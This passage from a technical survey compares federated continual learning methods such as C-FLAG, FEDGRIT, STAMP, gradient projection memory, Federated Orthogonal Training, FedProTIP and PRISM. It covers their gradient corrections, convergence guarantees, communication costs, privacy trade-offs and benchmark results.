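To save computation, a C-FLAG client refreshes the gradient of only one part of its data at each local step and reuses the most recent gradients for the rest. A client with three examples, for instance, recomputes one gradient and averages it with the two stored ones. Storing gradients takes memory. In the FEDGRIT paper's tests on CIFAR-100, C-FLAG's graphics memory use peaked at 12.65 gigabytes, compared with 4.40 for FedAvg.

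### C-FLAG's adaptive learning rates

Let $a_i$ be the sum of client $i$'s current-task gradients over its local steps, without the drift correction. The client computes $\Lambda_i = g_{\text{ref}} \cdot a_i$. If this is negative, local training has interfered with past tasks, and the client keeps its learning rate on current data but raises the rate on the memory step from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha_i = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\Lambda_i}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\right).$$

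C-FLAG starts with the same rate $\alpha$ for both parts, so the client's contribution to the global update is

$$-\alpha\left(g_{\text{ref}} + a_i - \frac{a_i \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The last two terms are A-GEM's projection, applied to a whole round of training. So C-FLAG projects the accumulated gradient and adds a step that lowers the buffer loss, much as GEM's margin does. This extra step can reverse some earlier forgetting, which projection alone can't do. For client A in the Fed-A-GEM example, with $a_A = (1, -3)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0.5, 0.5)$, the projected gradient is $(2, -2)$, and adding the extra step gives $(2.5, -1.5)$.

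If $\Lambda_i$ is positive, the client keeps $\alpha$ and rescales its step on current data to minimise an upper bound on forgetting. The formula requires the smoothness constant $L$, a bound on how fast the gradients can change, which users have to estimate for a deep network. It also does not account for progress on the new task. With the memory step size from the theorem below and a buffer that represented the past perfectly, it would set the learning rate on current data to zero.

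### What C-FLAG's convergence theorem guarantees

Let $f$ be the loss on all clients' past data and $x_t$ the global model after $t$ rounds on the new task. Keshri and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds

$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

so four times as many rounds halve the bound. The theorem does not require convex losses, but it does rely on several other assumptions:

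- All losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a limited rate.
- The buffer's gradient differs from the gradient on all past data by a bounded fraction, and the buffer is a uniform random sample, so that its errors average out.
- The buffer gradient is never more than a constant multiple of the current-task gradient, so it has to fade as the model finishes learning the new task.
- The memory step size stays constant, while the step size on current data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With constant step sizes for both, the bound on average forgetting no longer shrinks with more rounds.

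The result bounds the minimum gradient over rounds, including the starting model's gradient. A small gradient does not imply a low loss, and if the starting model had already learned the old tasks perfectly, its gradient would be zero and the inequality would hold even if every later round were harmful. The proof also gives a stronger bound, on the average squared gradient over all rounds, but this still does not bound forgetting in terms of accuracy.

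Keshri and colleagues also prove a faster convergence rate of $O(1/T)$ on the buffers and current data together. That proof uses equal, constant step sizes for both, whereas the guarantee for past data needs a shrinking step size on current data, so the two results apply to different step-size settings.

The experiments used five clients and told the model which task it was being tested on. With evenly divided data, C-FLAG reached 94.7% accuracy on split CIFAR-10 and 67.1% on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, compared with 89.8% and 50.5% for the best alternatives. With severe skew ($\alpha = 0.1$ in the Dirichlet split), it still led on CIFAR-100, with 42.7% against 38.8%, but on CIFAR-10 it reached 64.7%, compared with 78.1% for Ering, which is presumably replay from a ring buffer. Keshri and colleagues describe C-FLAG as better than all baselines, but their results support this only when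 clients have similar data.

### FEDGRIT: rebuilding old gradients at every step

C-FLAG still pools all past tasks into one gradient, computed at the start of the round. FEDGRIT gives clients enough information to estimate each past task's gradient wherever their own models have moved. It uses the first-order approximation

$$g_i(\theta) \approx g_i(\theta_0) + H_i\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the global model, $\theta$ is the client's current model, and $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on past task $i$. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For ResNet-18's 11 million weights, it would have more than $10^{14}$ entries, so FEDGRIT keeps only the few directions in which the loss curves most:

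1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them $\theta_0$.
2. For each past task, each chosen client computes the gradient on its stored examples. It also estimates the $r$ largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, by absolute size, and their eigenvectors. The Lanczos algorithm finds these from products of the Hessian with single vectors, so the client never builds the full matrix.
3. The server averages the gradients for each task, combines the clients' curvature estimates, compresses the result back to $r$ directions and sends everything to the clients.
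4. Before every local step, each client uses the formula above to estimate the old gradients at its own current model.
5. The client computes a fresh gradient on its current data, chooses a weight for each task and steps along the weighted sum.
6. After $E$ local steps, the server averages the clients' changes in weights.

In the two-weight example, the old loss has the Hessian $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, which has one non-zero eigenvalue, so a single direction is enough. When the client reaches $(1.8, 0)$, it has moved by $(-0.2, 0)$, and the correction is $(-0.2, -0.2)$, which is exactly the true old gradient there. A real network's Hessian changes as the weights move and has many more non-zero eigenvalues, so the estimate is only approximate. At the four checkpoints the team measured, the correction raised cosine similarity with the recomputed gradients by 0.03 to 0.16. The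 largest gain was from 0.54 to 0.71, late in the fifth task.

### Minimum-norm weighting

FEDGRIT does not project. Instead, each client takes the shortest vector that it can make by averaging the task gradients with non-negative weights:

$$\min_{w} \Big\| \sum_{i<K} w_i\, \tilde g_i + w_K\, g \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i \le K} w_i = 1$$

Here $\tilde g_i$ is the reconstructed gradient of past task $i$, $g$ is the gradient on the current batch and $K$ is the current task. If the shortest vector $d$ is not zero, its inner product with each of these gradients is at least $\|d\|^2$. To the extent that the gradients are accurate, a small step along $-d$ therefore lowers the loss on every task.

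Minimum-norm weighting solves the problem that pooling causes. In the earlier comparison of GEM and A-GEM, the two past tasks had gradients $(-1, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$ and the new task had $(1, 0)$. The new gradient did not conflict with the average of the past ones, so A-GEM took a step that raised task 1's loss by 1, in units of the learning rate. Minimum-norm weighting gives task 1 a weight of 0.4, task 2 zero and the new task 0.6. The resulting direction, $(0.2, 0.4)$, lowers the loss by 0.2 on task 1, 1 on task 2 and 0.2 on the new task, but the new task improves only a fifth as much as under A-GEM.

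The rule also favours short gradients, which can stall learning. At $(2, 0)$ in the two-weight example, the old gradient is exactly zero, so the shortest average is the zero vector and the model never moves, even though $(0, 2)$ solves both tasks. The point $(2, 0)$ is Pareto stationary, meaning that no direction lowers all the losses to first order. In real training, leftover gradients and sampling noise prevent an exact stall, but the new task may still get a small weight at first. The FEDGRIT team observed that this weight dropped when a task arrived and generally grew later.

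### FEDGRIT's retention bound

The team proves that, on average, the total loss on earlier tasks during a new task stays below its value at the start of that task plus a small allowance. The allowance covers noise in small-batch gradients and differences between the sampled clients and the rest. It shrinks as more clients take part, and the term for client differences disappears when all of them do. The bound applies only to the total, so one old task can still get worse if others improve.

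The bound requires every local update direction, on every client and in every round, to point partly along the gradient of the total old loss at the start of the new task. Like Fed-A-GEM's half-space constraint, this condition is defined by the same vector for all clients, so averaging preserves it. But the algorithm doesn't enforce it. Minimum-norm weighting guarantees agreement only with the gradients reconstructed at each client's current model, and these gradients differ between clients. The team acknowledges that server averaging may not preserve this local agreement. Its similarity measurements compare reconstructed gradients with recomputed ones, so they don't test whether the bound's condition holds.

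The permitted learning rate is also proportional to the size of the old gradient at the start of the task. If the model has learned its old tasks well, that gradient is close to zero, so the bound allows almost no movement.

A separate convergence result for FEDGRIT concerns Pareto stationarity when clients choose task weights as they train. The weighted gradient shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but only down to a floor set by how much clients' gradients differ. The floor disappears if those differences shrink along with the learning rate, which is unlikely when clients' data differ persistently.

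### The cost of sharing curvature

The FEDGRIT paper reports each selected client's traffic per round on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. FedAvg exchanged 86 megabytes, C-FLAG 257 and FEDGRIT 348. With $r = 3$, each past task requires one gradient and three eigenvectors, each as large as the model. A full refresh during the fifth task therefore sends 16 model-sized vectors in each direction. FEDGRIT's traffic grew to 1,718 megabytes with ten tasks and 3,298 with twenty, 38 times FedAvg's.

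Compression at the server keeps traffic from growing with the number of participating clients. Without it, traffic was 1,889 megabytes and accuracy was about two points higher. Compression also complicates privacy. The server needs each client's separate curvature estimates to combine them, so a protocol that reveals only sums could hide the individual gradients but could not simply be applied to this step. The server can also see a separate gradient for each past task, and the team warns that repeated messages about the same stored examples may leak information.

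### Testing the parts of FEDGRIT

The main component test used CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, in the class-incremental setting. Eight of 16 clients took part in each round, with three local steps each, and every client stored 400 examples. "Fixed" weights are the same for all clients, while "adaptive" weights are set by the minimum-norm rule at every step.

| Source of old gradients | Weights | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer (points) |
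|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own buffer | fixed | 35.3% | −17.2 |
| Client's own buffer | adaptive | 47.6% | −12.7 |
| Shared, no curvature correction | adaptive | 40.2% | −13.9 |
| Shared, with curvature correction | fixed | 39.5% | −11.8 |
| Shared, with curvature correction | adaptive | 54.7% | −6.1 |

The curvature correction took sharing gradients from about seven points worse than using each client's own buffer to about seven points better. Adaptive weights made a larger difference, adding 12 points with local buffers and 15 with corrected shared gradients.

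Staleness is not the only factor that affects accuracy. The 54.7% comes from refreshing the shared information every three rounds, while refreshing it every round gave 50.7% and every ten rounds gave 45.6%. Accuracy also peaked at three curvature directions, with about 51% for one and 50% for ten. The team chose the best settings on the same benchmark it used for the main comparison and did not tune the rival methods extensively, so some of FEDGRIT's lead on CIFAR-100 may come from tuning.

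The main comparison used two class-incremental benchmarks (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100) and two domain-incremental ones (Digit-10 and VLCS), in which the source of the images changes from task to task. FedAGC also corrects gradients, and FedPOCL adapts task weights using only each client's own buffer.

| Final average accuracy | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | Digit-10 | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 43.2% | 28.9% | 61.8% | 53.3% |
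| FedAGC | 41.8% | 33.8% | 62.7% | 52.7% |
| C-FLAG | 46.8% | 36.8% | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| FedPOCL | 47.1% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| FEDGRIT | 54.7% | 43.3% | 80.1% | 57.0% |

FEDGRIT beat C-FLAG by 4 to 11 points and FedAGC by 4 to 17. It led FedPOCL by only about one point on ImageNet100 and VLCS, less than the variation between FedPOCL's runs. FedPOCL needs no more communication than FedAvg, so the case for sharing curvature is weak on those two benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, FEDGRIT was more accurate than FedPOCL (26.9% versus 22.5%), but its backward transfer was slightly worse.

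### The apparent conflict with Fed-A-GEM

In the FEDGRIT team's test, clients did worse with an uncorrected shared gradient than with local buffers. In Dai and colleagues' Fed-A-GEM experiments, clients did about 11 points better with an uncorrected shared gradient than with A-GEM and their own buffers. The amount of local training can't easily explain why the results differ. Fed-A-GEM's clients took about 80 steps per round and FEDGRIT's took three, so staleness should have hurt Fed-A-GEM more, unless differences in learning rate made its clients' models change less.

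A more likely explanation is how each method uses the gradient. In Fed-A-GEM, the reference can only remove part of the client's fresh gradient, and only when the two conflict. In FEDGRIT, the old gradients are part of the update, so errors in them directly change its direction. These errors also affect how the gradients are weighted, since the minimum-norm rule gives more weight to short gradients. Dai and colleagues similarly found that averaging the shared gradient with the client's own, instead of projecting, did worse than FedAvg. Both sets of results suggest that clients should not train directly along an uncorrected shared gradient.

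The local alternatives also differ. Dai and colleagues compared sharing with local A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to constrain updates. FEDGRIT's local variant trains on the stored examples, with gradients computed at the client's current model. This makes it a form of replay, which usually outperforms A-GEM for a single learner.

The test setting probably matters too. Fed-A-GEM's gains were large when the model was given the task at test time, but much smaller in the class-incremental setting, which FEDGRIT's component test used. Fed-A-GEM also refreshed its reference gradient every round using all ten clients, whereas FEDGRIT took its shared gradients from half the clients and used them for three rounds. FEDGRIT's baselines did not include Fed-A-GEM, and no direct comparison has been reported. A useful test would compare projection with minimum-norm weighting on the same shared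 gradients, with and without the curvature correction, and vary the number of local steps.

### Matching gradients across tasks and clients

The remaining methods try to reconcile conflicting gradients without a shared reference. *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching* introduces STAMP, which is designed for clients whose tasks may have nothing in common, so that a gradient averaged over all clients' past tasks could be a poor guide for any one client.

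STAMP matches gradients twice. Each client first reconciles the gradients of its own past and current tasks, and the server then reconciles the updates from different clients. At both stages, the method starts from the average gradient $\bar g$ and looks within a distance $\kappa\|\bar g\|$ of it for the update that does most for the worst-off gradient. To find it, STAMP chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and make the weighted sum $g_w$ minimise

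$$g_w \cdot \bar g + \kappa\,\|\bar g\|\,\|g_w\|.$$

The update is then $\bar g + \kappa\|\bar g\|\, g_w / \|g_w\|$. For the three gradients in the minimum-norm example, $\kappa = 0.5$ gives about $(0.58, 1.09)$. This lowers the loss by 0.52 on task 1, 2.82 on task 2 and 0.58 on the new task. Each reduction is larger than with the minimum-norm update because the step is longer. With a small $\kappa$, the update stays close to the plain average and may leave conflicts unresolved.

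Each client computes its old-task gradients from its own stored examples using its latest local model, so the gradients are up to date but reflect only that client's history. To make small buffers more representative, STAMP selects examples whose average features are close to the class average, and 20 images per class were enough to avoid a large loss of accuracy.

The method sends no extra messages, so it uses the same amount of communication as FedAvg. The STAMP paper also describes it as compatible with secure aggregation, but this is doubtful for the server's matching step. That step needs each client's separate update to weight clients differently, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

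STAMP was tested with ten clients on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with either 20 or two classes per task. It was more accurate than FedAvg, for example by 41.3% to 27.2% on CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per task. In each of the four tests, however, some other method was more accurate than STAMP. LANDER, which trains on generated examples, reached 45.1% in that CIFAR-100 test but used almost three times as much network traffic. With two classes per task, FedAS, a method for personalised models, reached 58.2% against STAMP's 52.8% but forgot more than twice as much.

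Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FedAGC* that earlier gradient corrections neglect the combined effect of direction and length. A-GEM's projection, for example, depends only on the reference gradient's direction, not its length. FedAGC treats the old and new losses as separate objectives and uses an asymmetric correction to find an update for both. Clients choose past examples to replay by their closeness to a central point. The method also personalises models for groups of clients, so that they share useful knowledge and keep unrelated knowledge apart.

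That personalisation may partly explain why FedAGC did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-100 and VLCS in the FEDGRIT team's comparison, where the goal was to train one shared model. Zhang and colleagues report that FedAGC was effective in their own experiments.

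## Keeping updates out of directions that earlier tasks use

A-GEM and its federated versions compare each update with a gradient from old data, but the comparison is valid only near the weights at which the learner computed that gradient. A second family of projection methods records the directions that earlier tasks rely on, called the protected subspace, and removes the part of every later update that lies along them. The learner can then delete its old examples.

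### Orthogonal gradient descent

Orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores gradients in place of examples. When a task ends, the learner computes the gradient of the network's output on some of the training examples. It turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ that span the same directions, and then corrects every later gradient $g$ to

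$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (g \cdot v_i)\, v_i.$$

The method uses the gradient of the output because, unlike the gradient of the loss, it does not go to zero as the model learns the task. With a squared loss, the loss gradient is the output's error multiplied by the output gradient, so it shrinks as the error does.

Removing each update's component along the old task's output gradient solves the two-weight example from earlier sections. The old loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ comes from a model with output $w_1 + w_2$ and target 2. The output gradient is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, including the start $(2, 0)$, where A-GEM's reference gradient was zero. The new task's gradient there is $(2, 0)$, and removing its component along $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step goes to $(1.9, 0.1)$. Later steps also keep $w_1 + w_2$ at exactly 2 and shrink $w_1$ by 5% each,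 so training converges to $(0, 2)$, where both losses are zero. A-GEM ended with an old loss of 0.02, and Fed-A-GEM, which computes its reference gradient once per round, ended with 0.85.

The result is exact because the model is linear. In a deep network, the output gradients change as the weights move, so the stored ones slowly go out of date. Storing them also takes a lot of memory because each gradient has one entry per model parameter. For ResNet-18, 200 stored gradients would need about 9 gigabytes, some 15,000 times as much as 200 CIFAR images.

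### Why a layer's inputs are enough

Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021, needs far less storage because it works layer by layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$, a vector of length $d$, by a weight matrix $W$ to get $y = Wx$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top.$$

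Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $x$. Over a batch, each row is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs, so the gradient's rows always lie in the span of the layer's inputs. Keeping updates out of the span of an old task's inputs therefore keeps them out of every direction that task's gradient could take.

If the rows of a later update $\Delta W$ are perpendicular to an old input $x$, then $\Delta W x = 0$ and the layer's output on $x$ stays the same. The next layer then receives the same input as before, so its output also stays the same if its own update follows this rule. If every layer's update does, the network's final output on $x$ does not change. This holds for steps of any size, unlike the first-order rule behind A-GEM.

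A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but its inputs have only 512 dimensions, so the protected subspace needs at most 512 vectors of length 512. GPM keeps these vectors as the columns of a matrix $M$ and extends it after each task:

1. Run a sample of the task's examples through the trained network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Subtract the part that $M$ already covers, which leaves $\hat X = X - MM^\top X$.
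3. Compute the singular value decomposition $\hat X = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ in $\Sigma$ measures how strongly the inputs extend along the matching direction.
4. Add the leading columns of $U$ to $M$ until $M$ covers a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the energy of $X$, which is the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the first task's singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 127, and the first two account for 125, or 98%. With $\varepsilon = 0.95$, GPM protects the first two directions and leaves the other two free for later tasks.

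While training on the next task, the learner replaces each weight gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - MM^\top).$$

In the two-weight example, the old task consists of one input, $(1, 1)$, so $M$ has the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Projecting $G = (2, 0)$ gives $(1, -1)$, the same step that orthogonal gradient descent takes.

GPM projects every gradient, whether or not it conflicts with old tasks. This was harmful in Fed-A-GEM because the reference gradient also covered the current task. GPM avoids that problem because $M$ covers only finished tasks, but it still blocks steps that would have improved an old task. Each protected direction also leaves less room for new learning. If the old inputs span all $d$ dimensions and the learner protects them all, the layer can't change at all. The threshold is meant to prevent this by leaving some directions unprotected, which allows some forgetting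 along them.

### Subspaces that miss other clients' data

A client that runs GPM alone can protect only its own old inputs. Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output. Client A's old examples all have the input $(1, 0, 0)$ and client B's have $(0, 1, 0)$. Both compute the gradient $(2, 2, 1)$ on the new task. A sets the first entry to zero and returns $(0, 2, 1)$, while B sets the second to zero and returns $(2, 0, 1)$. The server's average is $(1, 1, 1)$, and applying it changes the output on both old inputs. If both clients used a basis that covered both inputs, each would return $(0, 0, 1)$ and neither output would change.

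*Federated Orthogonal Training* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2023) compared FedAvg, which doesn't protect earlier tasks, with clients running GPM separately. On split CIFAR-100, with at most two classes per client in each task, FedAvg reached 62.6% accuracy and separate GPM reached 34.2%. Separate GPM probably did worse because each client blocked different parts of the new task's update, while the averaged update still damaged earlier tasks. When the clients had similar data, the gap was only about four points.

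### Federated Orthogonal Training

The method that Bakman and colleagues propose, Federated Orthogonal Training (FOT), builds one subspace from all clients' data and does the projection at the server. Clients train normally and store nothing from earlier tasks. The server averages their updates with secure aggregation and projects the average before applying it. When a task ends, the clients and server spend one extra round extending the subspace:

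1. The server sends out the trained model and the current basis.
2. Each client runs its data through the model, collects each layer's inputs and subtracts the part that the basis already covers.
3. The client multiplies each remaining input $x_j$ by a random row vector $g_j^\top$ of length $s$, drawn from a normal distribution, and adds up the resulting matrices. This sum is its sketch.
4. The server receives only the sum of the clients' sketches, computes its singular value decomposition and adds the leading directions to the basis.

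The summed sketch equals $A = XG$, where the columns of $X$ are the remaining inputs of all clients and the rows of $G$ are the random vectors, so each column of $A$ is a random mixture of all these inputs. On average $AA^\top$ equals $s\,XX^\top$, so the strongest directions of $A$ approximate those of $X$, and the approximation improves as $s$ grows. The way examples are divided between clients doesn't change the sum, but it does affect the model that produces the activations, so Bakman and colleagues' conclusion that uneven data do not affect the method is true only of the sketch.

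Two formulas in the paper conflict with the rest of it. The server's projection multiplies the update from the left, which is correct only if the update has one row per input. The rest of the derivation uses the transposed layout. The threshold rule adds the share of the inputs that the old basis leaves uncovered, although the text describes it as the covered share. Applied as written, the rule would protect almost nothing after the first task.

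The experiments used 50 to 150 clients, with about half taking part in each round, and gave the model the task's identity at test time. The table shows final average accuracy when each client has at most two classes per task. The last column comes from training a separate model for each task, which rules out forgetting.

| Benchmark | Tasks | FedAvg | Replay | Separate GPM | FOT | One model per task |
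|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 80.1% | 82.8% | 72.2% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 62.6% | 58.6% | 34.2% | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Five image datasets | 5 | 67.7% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 20 | 41.0% | 49.2% | 29.6% | 62.1% | 58.7% |

Accuracy on old tasks fell by 2 points or less under FOT, compared with 9 to 33 points under FedAvg. On two benchmarks FOT even beat separate models, presumably because later tasks could reuse features from earlier ones. But the comparison with replay is weak. Clients stored an average of only one example each, whereas Dupuy and colleagues got their best results on Alexa data with 100 per device. Bakman and colleagues also dropped two of the three parts of Dong and colleagues' method, which left little more than replay.

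The extra round added little communication or computation in these tests. For a reduced ResNet-18, the sketches took up 0.64 megabytes and the model 2.56 megabytes. On split CIFAR-100, a client took 0.17 seconds to compute the sketches and 0.07 seconds for one training pass, but each task had 1,000 rounds of training.

In FOT, clients also send the server a sketch that summarizes their activations. Secure aggregation hides each client's sketch, but the server still learns the main directions of the pooled inputs to each layer, which at the first layer are patterns in the raw data. Bakman and colleagues tested a version that freezes the first layer after the first task, so that raw inputs never enter a later sketch. This version did slightly better on Mini-ImageNet (62.7%). Adding noise for a formal differential privacy guarantee ($\epsilon = 5$) lowered accuracy to 60.8%, still well ahead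 of the other methods.

### Projecting during local training

In FOT, clients train without any constraint, and the server then projects their averaged update, which removes part of it. If each client took one gradient step per round, projecting each client's update before averaging would give the same result. With many local steps, later gradients depend on earlier steps, so projecting only at the end can give a different result from projecting at every step.

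Suppose a single client trains the two-weight model until the new loss is zero in every round. Under FOT it goes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, a change of $(-2, 0)$, which the server projects to $(-1, 1)$. The global model moves to $(1, 1)$, then to $(0.5, 1.5)$, halving its distance to $(0, 2)$ each round. If the client instead projects its own gradients, it reaches $(0, 2)$ in the first round. The global model's old loss stays zero in both cases, so server projection only slows convergence here.

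*FedProTIP* (Cha, Chen and Vikalo, 2025) has each client apply GPM's projection to every local gradient, using a basis that all clients share. To build this basis after each task, each client samples activations from its own data, removes the part that the basis already covers, and sends the leading directions of the rest to the server. The server starts with the first client's directions and, for each further client, adds only the part that lies outside the current subspace, so the result spans everything that any client sent.

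This union treats a direction as equally important whether one client found it or all did, while FOT's pooled sketch gives more weight to directions that carry more of the total input. The union therefore protects rare data better, but it can also fill up with directions that come from one client's noise. Cha and colleagues found some sign of this, with slightly higher accuracy from 512 activation samples than from 1,024 or 2,048.

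The thresholds are not comparable between methods either. FedProTIP keeps directions until the sum of their singular values reaches the chosen share of the total, whereas GPM sums the squared singular values. With singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 1, a threshold of 0.95 would keep all four directions under FedProTIP's rule and two under GPM's.

Cha and colleagues also prove a bound on forgetting. In one round of a later task, the old loss rises on average by at most

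$$\beta S \eta G^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} L S^2 \eta^2 G^2,$$

where $S$ is the number of local steps, $G$ bounds the size of the gradients and $L$ bounds how fast they change. The coefficient $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old gradient's length that remains in the directions still open to updates. In the two-weight example $\beta$ is zero. In general it is not, and with the learning rate that the analysis recommends, the bound on total damage from each later task grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

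### Predicting the task at test time

Projection preserves a network's internal features for old tasks, but in the class-incremental setting the network must also choose between the classes of all tasks. FedProTIP reuses the protected subspaces to predict which task an input belongs to. It keeps a separate set of directions for each task at the last layer and measures how much of the input's activation falls within each set, which gives a profile such as $(0.9, 0.3, 0.2)$ for three tasks. Every client computes a profile for each task from its training data and sends it to the server. At test time, the server finds each client's stored profile that is closest in angle to the input's profile, takes a majority vote across clients, and uses the output layer of the winning task.

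The main experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and five clients, all of which took part in every round. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DomainNet contains 345 classes in six visual styles, with one style per task. The table gives final average accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$ when the model is not told which task an input comes from. LANDER is the generative replay method from the STAMP comparison.

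| | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | DomainNet, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| LANDER | 37.6% | 24.0% | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| FOT | 41.8% | 26.3% | 16.3% | 24.1% |
| FedProTIP, no task prediction | 48.4% | 35.6% | 22.8% | 28.9% |
| FedProTIP | 86.0% | 54.5% | 25.6% | 25.3% |

On CIFAR-100, task prediction adds 38 points and brings accuracy almost to the 86.3% that the method reaches when it is given the task. The predictor chose the right task at least 97.8% of the time, which looks too high for single images. The method section describes a single test sample, but Cha and colleagues write in their batch-size test that small batches make the activation profiles noisier, which implies that the server may average over a batch of test images that all come from one task. If it does, the method has information about the task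 that the other methods don't, and the 86% is not a normal class-incremental score.

Task prediction also becomes less accurate as the number of tasks grows, falling to 41% on the last of 20 ImageNet-R tasks. On DomainNet, where all tasks share the same classes, a single shared output layer did better than choosing between separate ones. Prediction may fail entirely if two tasks use the same inputs with different labels, because the activations would then contain no information about which task applies.

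Pretraining also matters. When Cha and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and told the model which task each test example came from, LANDER reached 73.7% accuracy, FedProTIP 68.8% and FOT 67.1%. Without that information, LANDER reached 29.4% and FedProTIP without its task predictor reached 24.8%. Projection alone therefore beat LANDER's generated examples only when the network started with good features from pretraining.

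Local projection beat server projection on CIFAR-100 at every level of severe skew that Cha and colleagues tried ($\alpha$ from 0.2 down to 0.05). They attribute this to interference that builds up in the clients' models before averaging, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the server's projection removes any protected component from the averaged weights. Part of the gap may come from slower progress, as in the two-weight example, and from the running averages in the network's normalisation layers, which projection doesn't cover. FOT's settings may also have hurt its results in the main comparison. Cha and colleagues raised its threshold by 0.01 per task, ten times the increase that Bakman and colleagues used, and a higher threshold protects more directions and leaves less room to learn.

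### What clients reveal through their subspaces

FedProTIP sends less data than FOT. On CIFAR-100, its directions took 9.8 megabytes for the first task and 0.3 for the tenth, because later tasks add fewer new directions, while FOT's sketches took 48 megabytes for every task. But standard FedProTIP sends each client's directions separately, so the server learns which features dominate each client's data. Cha and colleagues argue in their main text that FOT raises privacy concerns because its clients share activations. In their appendix, they more accurately describe FOT as sending randomised sketches under secure aggregation, and concede that their own standard protocol exposes individual clients.

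The paper offers a variant that fixes this. Each client multiplies its directions, weighted by their singular values, by a private random matrix to form a sketch, and the server receives only the sum of the sketches. With sketches of width 128, each client sent 16 megabytes per task and accuracy was 85.6%. With width 64, accuracy fell to 75.4%, mostly because task prediction got worse. Clients still send their activation profiles for task prediction separately.

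### PRISM and spurious isolation

FOT and FedProTIP update a whole network or most of it. With large pretrained models, clients usually freeze the network and train only LoRA adapters. Some designs give each layer several adapters, called experts, and a router that sends each input to one or a few of them. The hope is that different tasks will use different experts and so not interfere with each other.

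In *PRISM*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) tested this on three models that answer questions about images, with four experts per layer and six tasks. The router separated the inputs, sending between 54% and 99.5% of each task's traffic to that task's most-used expert. But when they compared the gradients of each pair of tasks inside the expert that the pair used most, 43 of 45 cosines were zero or negative, with a low of −0.34. They call this spurious isolation. Freezing the router after the first task barely helped, changing backward transfer from −7.1 to −6.8 points.

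Their explanation is that a router can only give examples non-negative weights. If most gradients from one task point roughly opposite to those from another, any positively weighted sum of one task's gradients conflicts with any such sum of the other's. The proof assumes that both tasks send some traffic to the expert, so it doesn't apply to a router that keeps them entirely apart. No router can do that for every pair of tasks when there are more tasks than experts.

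Wu and colleagues also argue that GPM's activation subspaces are a poor fit for frozen models. All tasks pass through the same frozen layers, so their activations lie in one shared space. If that space has $r$ dimensions and each task protects $k$ of them, the protected subspaces of any two tasks overlap by at least $2 - r/k$. For example, if each task protects 75 of 100 dimensions, any two tasks share at least 50 of their 75, or two thirds. Measured overlaps were 0.70 to 0.74 for activations and 0.15 to 0.19 for gradients. Overlap means that a new task needs directions already blocked by earlier tasks, though it does not weaken the protection of those tasks.

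PRISM therefore protects gradient directions and keeps a separate basis for each expert. For each expert, a client adds up the products $g g^\top$ of its gradients, weighted by how strongly the router chose that expert, and uploads a compressed version. The server combines these with the record from earlier tasks and keeps the $k$ strongest directions. Because $k$ is fixed, strong directions from later tasks can replace weaker ones from earlier tasks. Clients then project the gradients of both matrices in each adapter out of the protected subspace, since projecting only one would leave part of the update in it.

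The proof that this protection survives averaging takes one line. Let $P$ be the matrix that extracts the protected component and $\tilde g_c$ the projected gradient of client $c$, so that $P \tilde g_c = 0$. For any averaging weights $p_c$,

$$P \sum_c p_c\, \tilde g_c = \sum_c p_c\, P \tilde g_c = 0.$$

This argument works for any weights, whereas Fed-A-GEM's half-space needed them to be non-negative. It also holds when momentum carries over between rounds, as long as the basis stays the same throughout the task. However, all clients must use the same basis. When Wu and colleagues let each client keep its own, accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model fell from 66.0% to 61.3%, the largest drop in their ablation. The argument also covers FedProTIP, but it applies to gradients, and the experiments used AdamW, which can undo the projection, as it can with GEM.

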